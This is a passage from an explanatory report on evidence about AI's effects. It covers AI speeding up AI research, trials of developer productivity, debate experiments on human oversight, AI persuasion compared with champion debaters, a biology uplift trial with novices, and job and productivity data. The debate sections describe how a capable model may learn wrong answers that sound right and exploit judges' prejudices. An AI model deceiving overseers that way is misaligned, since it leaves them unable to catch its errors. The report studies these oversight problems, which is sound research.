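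Other corrections could reverse the result. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and recent models have probably helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine points, the return over those points was already about 15 per cent. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. If effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent observed.

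In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also omits a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, includes this loop.

An acceleration could also be narrow or short. AI is best at work that a computer can check automatically, such as making code run faster. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double it, and overall progress then depends on parts of research where AI helps less. Software could improve very quickly on automatically checked tasks for a year with little effect on the wider economy.

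### Randomised trials with programmers

The fourfold figure comes from engineers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers believed AI had made them faster.

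A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial.

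Withholding tasks could hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on seven and eight hours on each of the other three, so it saves her 24 hours out of 100. If she withholds those three tasks because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will show no saving. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away more people. It also couldn't measure time properly when developers ran several AI agents at once.

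METR believes that AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates are more likely too low than too high. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, reanalyses the trial using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect and finds a speed-up of about 20 per cent. That is far below fourfold, but the trial tested 2025 tools on open-source projects, while Anthropic's engineers were using a much newer model on their own company's code.

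The first trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up a frontier laboratory today. In a later METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but these estimates have the same problem as Anthropic's figure.

### Code, tasks and research progress

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But research doesn't speed up eightfold when one step does. If writing code took 40 per cent of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would take $0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65$ of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit because people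 can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The extra code may also be unnecessarily long, or serve experiments that were hardly worth running.

In September, Anthropic published a task-based measure, the R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and engineering tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

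In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that leading means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely in more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

If Claude rates its own role fairly, the index shows that the way people at Anthropic work is changing rapidly, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work. If all tasks used to take equally long, and the 26 per cent now took no time while nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If the tasks on which Claude collaborates also took half as long, it would be about 2.4 times as fast. The tasks that AI leads could also be the least important ones, and choosing the right experiment may matter more than running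 many others well.

OpenAI's measurements have similar limits. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts eight hours of running time the same whether they lead to a discovery or a dead end.

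The success rate of agents is a better measure of whether AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI found that this rate generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents produced. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so the record can't be attributed entirely to AI.

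The median researcher's spending on agents rose from around 150 dollars a day in July to about 600 in late August. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became Astra. If so, researchers thought the new model was worth using much more heavily, which is some evidence that more capable models increase research effort. But researchers don't pay for this use themselves, so their spending is a weaker sign of the model's value than a customer's would be.

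### Has the pace doubled?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)). This could be true even if engineers are four times as productive. If labour and computing power count equally and $\sigma = 1$, four times the labour doubles research effort. With $a = 0.7$, doubling research effort makes progress only $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, times as fast. Under these assumptions, productivity would have to rise more than sevenfold to double the pace of progress.

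METR independently assessed Anthropic in October. According to Globaia, an educational website, METR's report of 5 November estimated that the company's progress had about doubled. METR's figure is higher than one Anthropic had published, mainly because it includes newer models that the company has not released. METR's estimate is the strongest sign of acceleration so far, but a company also makes faster progress when it buys more chips and hires more people. Deciding whether Anthropic has passed its threshold requires separating AI's contribution from that of the added chips and staff.

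Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities began rising faster in early 2024. That was about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so AI's help with research is unlikely to have been the main cause. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

Even a doubling caused entirely by AI need not be self-sustaining. If a new model doubled the pace once and its successors added nothing, the speedup would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Cunningham's condition. Governments would have about half as long to prepare, but progress would not keep accelerating. A threshold based on the current pace is easier to check, but Cunningham's condition gives more warning of what might come next.

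### What outsiders would need to know

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that outsiders don't know how much computing power went into most models since 2024, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better software. They add that outsiders don't know how laboratories divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, or what share of technical advances AI produces.

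OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters without knowing the starting share. An increase from 0.01 to 1 per cent would hardly matter, but one from 0.3 to 30 per cent would be a major change in how the company does research.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating $\sigma$ cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would have to be very precise. In the formula above, doubling labour alone raises effort by 33 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, and few managers could distinguish the two. The difference becomes obvious with a hundred times the labour, but no manager has experienced such an increase.

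Outside evaluators could use the access Anthropic has promised them to look at all of these figures without publishing trade secrets. But in the October assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The company's own figure for safety's share was about 6 per cent for one week in July. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

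Better access would still leave the effect of capabilities on research effort uncertain, because laboratories haven't measured it well themselves. They could do so by giving a new model to a random half of their research teams while the rest keep the old one for a few months. Judges who didn't know which model each team had used could then compare the results. Anthropic has already accepted a shorter delay of this kind with its 14-day wait.

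## Experiments with people on oversight, persuasion and misuse

Developers need to know whether people notice a model's mistakes, how easily it changes their minds, and how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm. Experiments with random assignment can measure all three, as well as the speed of research teams.

### Letting people play the AI's part

Developers train models partly by asking people which of two answers is better and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that this can fail even if the machine learning works perfectly, because the model also learns people's mistakes. People lack expert knowledge, favour their own group and answer differently when a question is reworded. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the paper notes that how wrong people judge an action to be can depend on whether the question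 includes the word "morally".

The problem grows as models improve, because a capable model may learn to give wrong answers that sound right. Irving and others had proposed a remedy called debate in 2018. It works as follows:

1. A person asks a question, and two copies of a model give different answers.
2. The copies take turns defending their own answer and attacking the other.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
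4. Training rewards whatever won, so the model gets better at winning.

Suppose two copies debate where to go on holiday, with the first answering Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge only has to assess the last disputed point, and doesn't need to have thought of the passport problem. If both copies argue well, a short debate is informative, because the loser would have raised a better objection if it had one.

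Debate depends on the truth being the easiest position to defend in front of the human judge. A judge who can follow an honest correction may reach conclusions she couldn't have reached alone. But if she accepts any argument that suits her prejudices, training will produce a model that exploits them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but they didn't know which side of the threshold most people were on.

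The models of 2019 couldn't hold such debates, so the proposal was to have people play all three parts. In the simplest version, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one of them lies about it. Both argue by marking rectangles on the picture, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. The honest debater won most informal games by forcing the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller areas. But the judge could also win by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to lie quickly. An AI might not have this difficulty, so a judge who relied on this trick would learn little about supervising one.

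They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In the first, even the layperson who had sat through the debate believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. In the second, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest expert. These two debates are only anecdotal evidence, and the researchers worried most that such experiments would give false reassurance, because experts have more practice at explaining things than at lying about them. Debaters therefore need to practise winning before an experiment can show how good the judges are.

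OpenAI planned to hire social scientists full time for this work, but few such jobs followed. The forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, by a computational cognitive scientist, estimates perhaps zero to two openings a year. The jobs suited people with a doctorate who had run large experiments and could program. One applicant for a similar job at DeepMind said the early stages of the application covered neural networks and coding, with no questions about research on human subjects.

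The post is a useful warning to anyone planning a career around the paper's title. It is weaker evidence about the value of the experiments, since universities, a government institute and an independent research group ran most of those described below. Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behavioral Science*, also see a wider role for social scientists. They propose having models play the games that economists use to study people, such as dividing a sum of money, and inferring what goal a model acts as if it had. A regulator could do this without seeing the company's code.

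### How well people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first experiments with real debates, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy, a simpler method in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is right half the time. But the debaters in that experiment could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Later debates without this advantage didn't consistently do better than asking the judge directly.

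Consultancy matters because it resembles how people use AI today, with one model giving one explanation. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in the 2023 experiment happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

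The more recent experiments also recorded what judges believed beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked both groups whether disputed claims about the disease were true. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on subjects few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of their judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, and each judge read only one debate.

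| Experiment | What the judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. In the Covid experiment, though, debate's advantage over the adviser came mostly from people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

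The gain in the newer study is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The percentages match a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 judges, and a group that small leaves a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 68 per cent for the final accuracy. Debate undid some of the damage from false beliefs, but the experiment doesn't show that it made the judges reliable. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Their test gives a p-value of 1.0 for that rise, so it isn't evidence of a real effect.

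Groups of judges may do better than individuals, for a reason the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. If seven judges make independent errors and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 71 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 29 per cent. Voting therefore improves accuracy only when each judge is right more than half the time, and it helps much less when all the judges fall for the same argument.

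Developers would like AI judges to do this work because people are slow and expensive, but the evidence on AI judges conflicts. In the Covid experiment, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5 per cent of the time, more often than the people themselves. In the newer study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall might be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four kinds of oversight, including debate. Every kind succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, so a good result with this year's model may not hold for the next one.

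Suppose a company wants to release a model that changes its customers' security settings, and an employee must approve each change after reading the model's explanation. This is the consultancy setup used in the Covid experiment, where the adviser argued for the wrong answer in 230 sessions. Judges were right in 61 per cent of those sessions beforehand and in 37 per cent afterwards. The result may not carry over to security settings, but the company shouldn't count the employee's approval as a safeguard until it has tested whether she rejects bad changes that come with good explanations. It could add a second model to argue against each change, but even if she then judged as well as the people who heard Covid debates, she would be wrong about three times in ten.

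### Persuasion against champions and professionals

Part of the danger from a single adviser is that models are now very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI with people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the British monarchy, from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. Their randomly assigned partner was an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chatbot that talked about something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

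The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. If the researchers had recruited only ordinary people, they would have found a lead for AI almost twice as large as its lead over the debaters.

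They then looked for the cause of the AI's lead. After coaching that included practice against the AI, 43 of the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. But when the AI had to write short messages at human speed, the lead disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with a debater's 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. Its advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it supplies. That information isn't always true, and some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders.

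In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. In the June version of the paper, the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more per person than the non-political chat, and AI raised 17.2 pence more. A later revision puts AI's lead over the canvassers at 14.7 pence instead of 10.8. It also reports a follow-up survey from September 2026, which found that after several months the effects of both human and AI persuaders on opinion had shrunk substantially and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

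For elections, the size of the audience matters at least as much as the effect of one conversation. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.13 points. If those voters would otherwise have talked to a champion debater, the model would add less than 0.05 points. Shifts this small could decide a very close vote, but most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot unless someone pays them. A company about to release a persuasive model should therefore pay more attention to automated accounts that can start millions of conversations than to how persuasive the model is in each one.

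A developer could also shorten the model's messages in political conversations, which removed its advantage over debaters in the experiment. But users who want a thorough explanation would no longer get one, and anyone running a freely downloadable model could ignore the limit. People who supervise AI face a different risk because they talk to the same model every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things that still need testing.

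### A laboratory trial with novices

People worry that AI models could help untrained people do dangerous biology that only specialists could do before. Models score well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

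The main outcome, chosen before the trial began, was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes in total, the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had chosen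 in advance.

The trial doesn't show whether the models were safe or dangerous. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The interval also includes the possibility of no effect. The novices didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so someone who succeeded at every task would still have been a long way from making a weapon.

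The models' age limits the result further. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial. These models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models may not make those mistakes, and novices may have become better at using AI models. The trial was a year old by the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. It gives a baseline for mid-2025, so a company can't assume that its upper limit of 2.62 holds for a newer model.

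The trial's results could support a wide range of decisions, even about the models it tested. Suppose a company's advisers put the chance that a novice causes a biological disaster without the model at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the damage at a trillion dollars. If the model multiplied that chance by the same factor as success at a task, a factor of 1.42 would add 420 million dollars a year to the expected loss. A factor of 2.62 would add 1.62 billion, and a factor of 0.74 would reduce the loss by 260 million. If release were worth a billion dollars a year to society, the break-even factor would be 2, which is well inside the interval. Better evidence could therefore change the decision, so waiting for it has option value.

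The advisers would also have to adjust for what the trial left out. Filters should make the released model less helpful to attackers than the trial version, unless they bypass the filters or steal the weights. Difficulty obtaining materials would also reduce the model's effect, but an attacker who already had some training might benefit more than a novice.

### A trial that could change a release decision

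Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, which was right for their question. A company about to release a new model needs a different control group, because attackers already have older models. The company should give one group the new model and another group the best model anyone can download. A third group with only the internet would show how much danger already exists.

Such a trial would need many more people than 153. The original plan assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the actual success rates, detecting a doubling with the same reliability would take roughly 350 people per group, by the standard formula. Three groups would mean more than 1,000 people in a laboratory for eight weeks. A cheaper option is to measure how far each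 person gets, which provides some information from almost everyone. A small pilot would also help to set the sample size. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish, and both predictions were much too high.

The participants should resemble the people the company is worried about. Four fifths of those in the trial were undergraduates, and their pay didn't depend on how much progress they made each day. A determined attacker might work longer hours or have some training, so a second trial could recruit laboratory technicians. For debate experiments, a random sample shows how ordinary users judge an argument, but a company could instead train the people who will supervise its models and keep only the best. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges" this way, as researchers had found unusually good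 forecasters. The company should then test the judges it keeps on new questions, because some will have scored well by luck.

Before the trial starts, the company should publish the main outcome and the analysis it will use. If it tests five separate outcomes and the model has no effect on any of them, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Such choices mattered in the biology trial, where the result for growing cells narrowly missed significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but reached it among those who attended regularly (p = 0.025). Someone could report only the second figure to raise alarm, or only the main outcome to reassure. Readers can weigh both because the researchers registered in advance which one took priority.

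The published plan should also say what the company will do with each result. It could commit to releasing the model if the whole confidence interval lies below a 1.5-fold increase over the best free model, and to delaying release until it has better filters if the whole interval lies above. If the interval includes 1.5, the company could limit access to vetted customers while it recruits more participants. It should measure the outcome directly rather than rely on people's opinions of whether the model helped. Developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the biology trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

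## Measuring and forecasting effects on jobs and output

A laboratory trial measures what a few hundred people do with a model over a few weeks, but a finance ministry worried about lost tax revenue needs to know how millions of jobs will change over many years. A chain of effects connects the two. People use a model, some of their tasks take less time, their employers produce more or hire fewer people, wages and employment change, and eventually national output does too.

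A large time saving on one task can become a small saving for the whole economy. Suppose AI halves the time accountants spend drafting reports, which is a fifth of their work. That frees a tenth of their time. If only half of accountants use AI this way, the profession saves 5 per cent of its time. If accountants earn 1 per cent of the country's wages, the saving is 0.05 per cent of national labour costs. There is no saving if they spend the freed time making their reports longer but no more useful.

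### What usage data record

The Anthropic Economic Index covers the first link. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to a list of the tasks that make up each occupation, and publishes the share of conversations about each task. It also labels each use as automation, where Claude does the task, or augmentation, where Claude helps a person do it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the March 2025 release covered only the consumer application, while later ones also cover other companies' software that runs on Claude. A task's share can therefore rise between releases simply because the index covers more kinds of use.

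Shares can mislead in other ways. If conversations about law double while all conversations triple, law's share falls by a third, even though lawyers are using Claude twice as much. The index also leaves out people who use a rival's model or none, and it doesn't record what happens after a conversation ends. If a translator hands Claude a whole document, Anthropic would label the conversation as automation whether the translator loses the client the next month or takes on three more.

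Usage data become more informative when researchers join them to employment records, as in several projects described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first*. *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*, an *Economist* article reprinted in Hindustan Times, is therefore harsh in dismissing the index as "a random collection of data about usage". On its own, the index is most useful for product decisions. If many accountants hand whole tax returns to Claude, Anthropic has a good reason to test Claude on tax returns, but a minister deciding how much to set aside for unemployment benefits would learn little from the same figure.

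Anthropic also sorts sessions with its coding agent into nine kinds of activity, such as building something new or fixing something broken. These categories show what people wanted from a session, but not whether anyone used the result.

### From written code to used software

Researchers can trace a productivity gain furthest in software, where every stage of production leaves a record. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's records in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* and found that pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company reached its target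 in the tenth month.

AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output by 46 per cent when they compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave increases of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they accept that its exact size is uncertain.

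The engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers covered about 84 per cent of pull requests by the end. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against slow damage to the code. A manager who looks only at the doubled output might cut staff, and could easily cut the experienced reviewers who were already in short supply.

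The company also paid for AI tools without limits, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average. Its monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

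| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

The doubling at one company and the 30 per cent rise in releases on GitHub are compatible because they come from different stages. Either figure could mislead someone who took it as a measure of the whole industry's output.

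Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and launch the product, and extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In the equal-weights formula used earlier for research labour and computing power, this means doubling the code raises finished output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. A developer that wants its next model to increase the supply of finished software should probably work on testing and review before making the model write faster.

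The gain shrinks again when the software reaches its users. Since mid-2025, new applications have become more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but their total use in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

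### Fewer jobs for beginners

An employer whose staff work faster can sell more or hire fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for changes in employment in the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers, up to June 2026. They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. (A job is exposed if a language model could greatly shorten many of its tasks, whether or not anyone uses one.)

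Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent, so the figure does not mean that AI destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs.

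Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing the ones they had. The decline is largest in occupations where people use Claude mainly for automation. This pattern is consistent with AI now doing the routine work that firms used to give to beginners.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is a more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so a firm with many remote staff has reason to prefer experienced people. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries. When they tested each explanation separately, the junior share of hires was predicted to fall by 2025 by around five percentage points more in occupations with high exposure to AI or remote work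 than in those with low exposure. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because both affect largely the same jobs. The rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and to remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom, so comparing these two occupations can't show whether AI or remote work caused a difference between them.

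The timing of the first decline in junior hiring suggests remote work more than AI as the cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasises that the decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

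Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. They point out that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall wasn't simply the end of a hiring boom. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

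Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a decline among young workers in Denmark, but that it had little connection with whether their employers had adopted AI.

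Remote work seems to explain the start of the decline better than AI does, since the AI of 2022 could replace very few employees. It explains less convincingly why the American gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026, long after the move to remote work and while AI agents were improving quickly. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they can't show whether remote work explains the latest part of the change.

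The best way for a government to help young people may depend on the cause. If it is remote work, better management may be enough. Lambert and Schindler cite a study in which one office day a month raised productivity compared with fully remote work. If the cause is AI, beginners may need a new way to gain experience that employers no longer pay for. A subsidy for apprenticeships with in-person training could help in both cases, so a government could introduce one before economists agree on the cause.

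### From cheaper tasks to national output

National statistics show little effect from AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, describes the effects as small and somewhat mixed for the labour market and small for productivity. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

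The clearest effects come more from building AI than from using it. Investment in data centres has surged, and demand for components such as memory chips has helped to raise headline inflation. A central bank setting interest rates now faces these higher prices but can't yet count on the productivity gains that might later reduce them.

Forecasters try to work out how large those gains could be. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu starts from individual tasks. He treats about 20 per cent of work as exposed to AI and expects firms to find it profitable to automate about a quarter of that within ten years, so AI changes about 5 per cent of all work. If the average cost saving on those tasks is about 14 per cent, the gain in total factor productivity is

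$$0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.14 = 0.007,$$

or 0.7 per cent over the decade. This matches the figure of about 0.07 percentage points a year that Karger and colleagues attribute to him. American total factor productivity has recently grown by about 1 per cent a year, so AI would barely change the trend.

Other inputs give very different results. The first row below uses Acemoglu's figures, and the others are invented.

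| Work exposed | Share of it automated in ten years | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 1.8% |

The multiplication is accurate only for small changes, so the last row is a rough guide at best. Still, getting ten times Acemoglu's result doesn't require any extreme assumption. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different assumptions about adoption and profitable automation and estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

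Tyler Cowen of George Mason University objects that the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes that AI "will not be doing new things", as Hindustan Times quotes him. The formula counts only savings on work people already do, so it would leave out a new medicine. If new products added 5 per cent to output over ten years without requiring extra labour or capital, that would be about seven times the total gain Acemoglu calculates. This is a serious omission, but Cowen's objection doesn't provide a number for forecasters to use instead. The new applications on GitHub and in the app stores show that people don't necessarily use more new products when more are available, though they would probably use a successful medicine.

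Empiricrafting's 2024 blog post *Sci-fi economics* disagrees with Acemoglu's conclusions but praises him for writing down his assumptions, because critics can then challenge them one at a time. One of its criticisms is that he too easily dismisses the possibility that firms may buy more equipment for each worker, which would make output grow by more than total factor productivity does.

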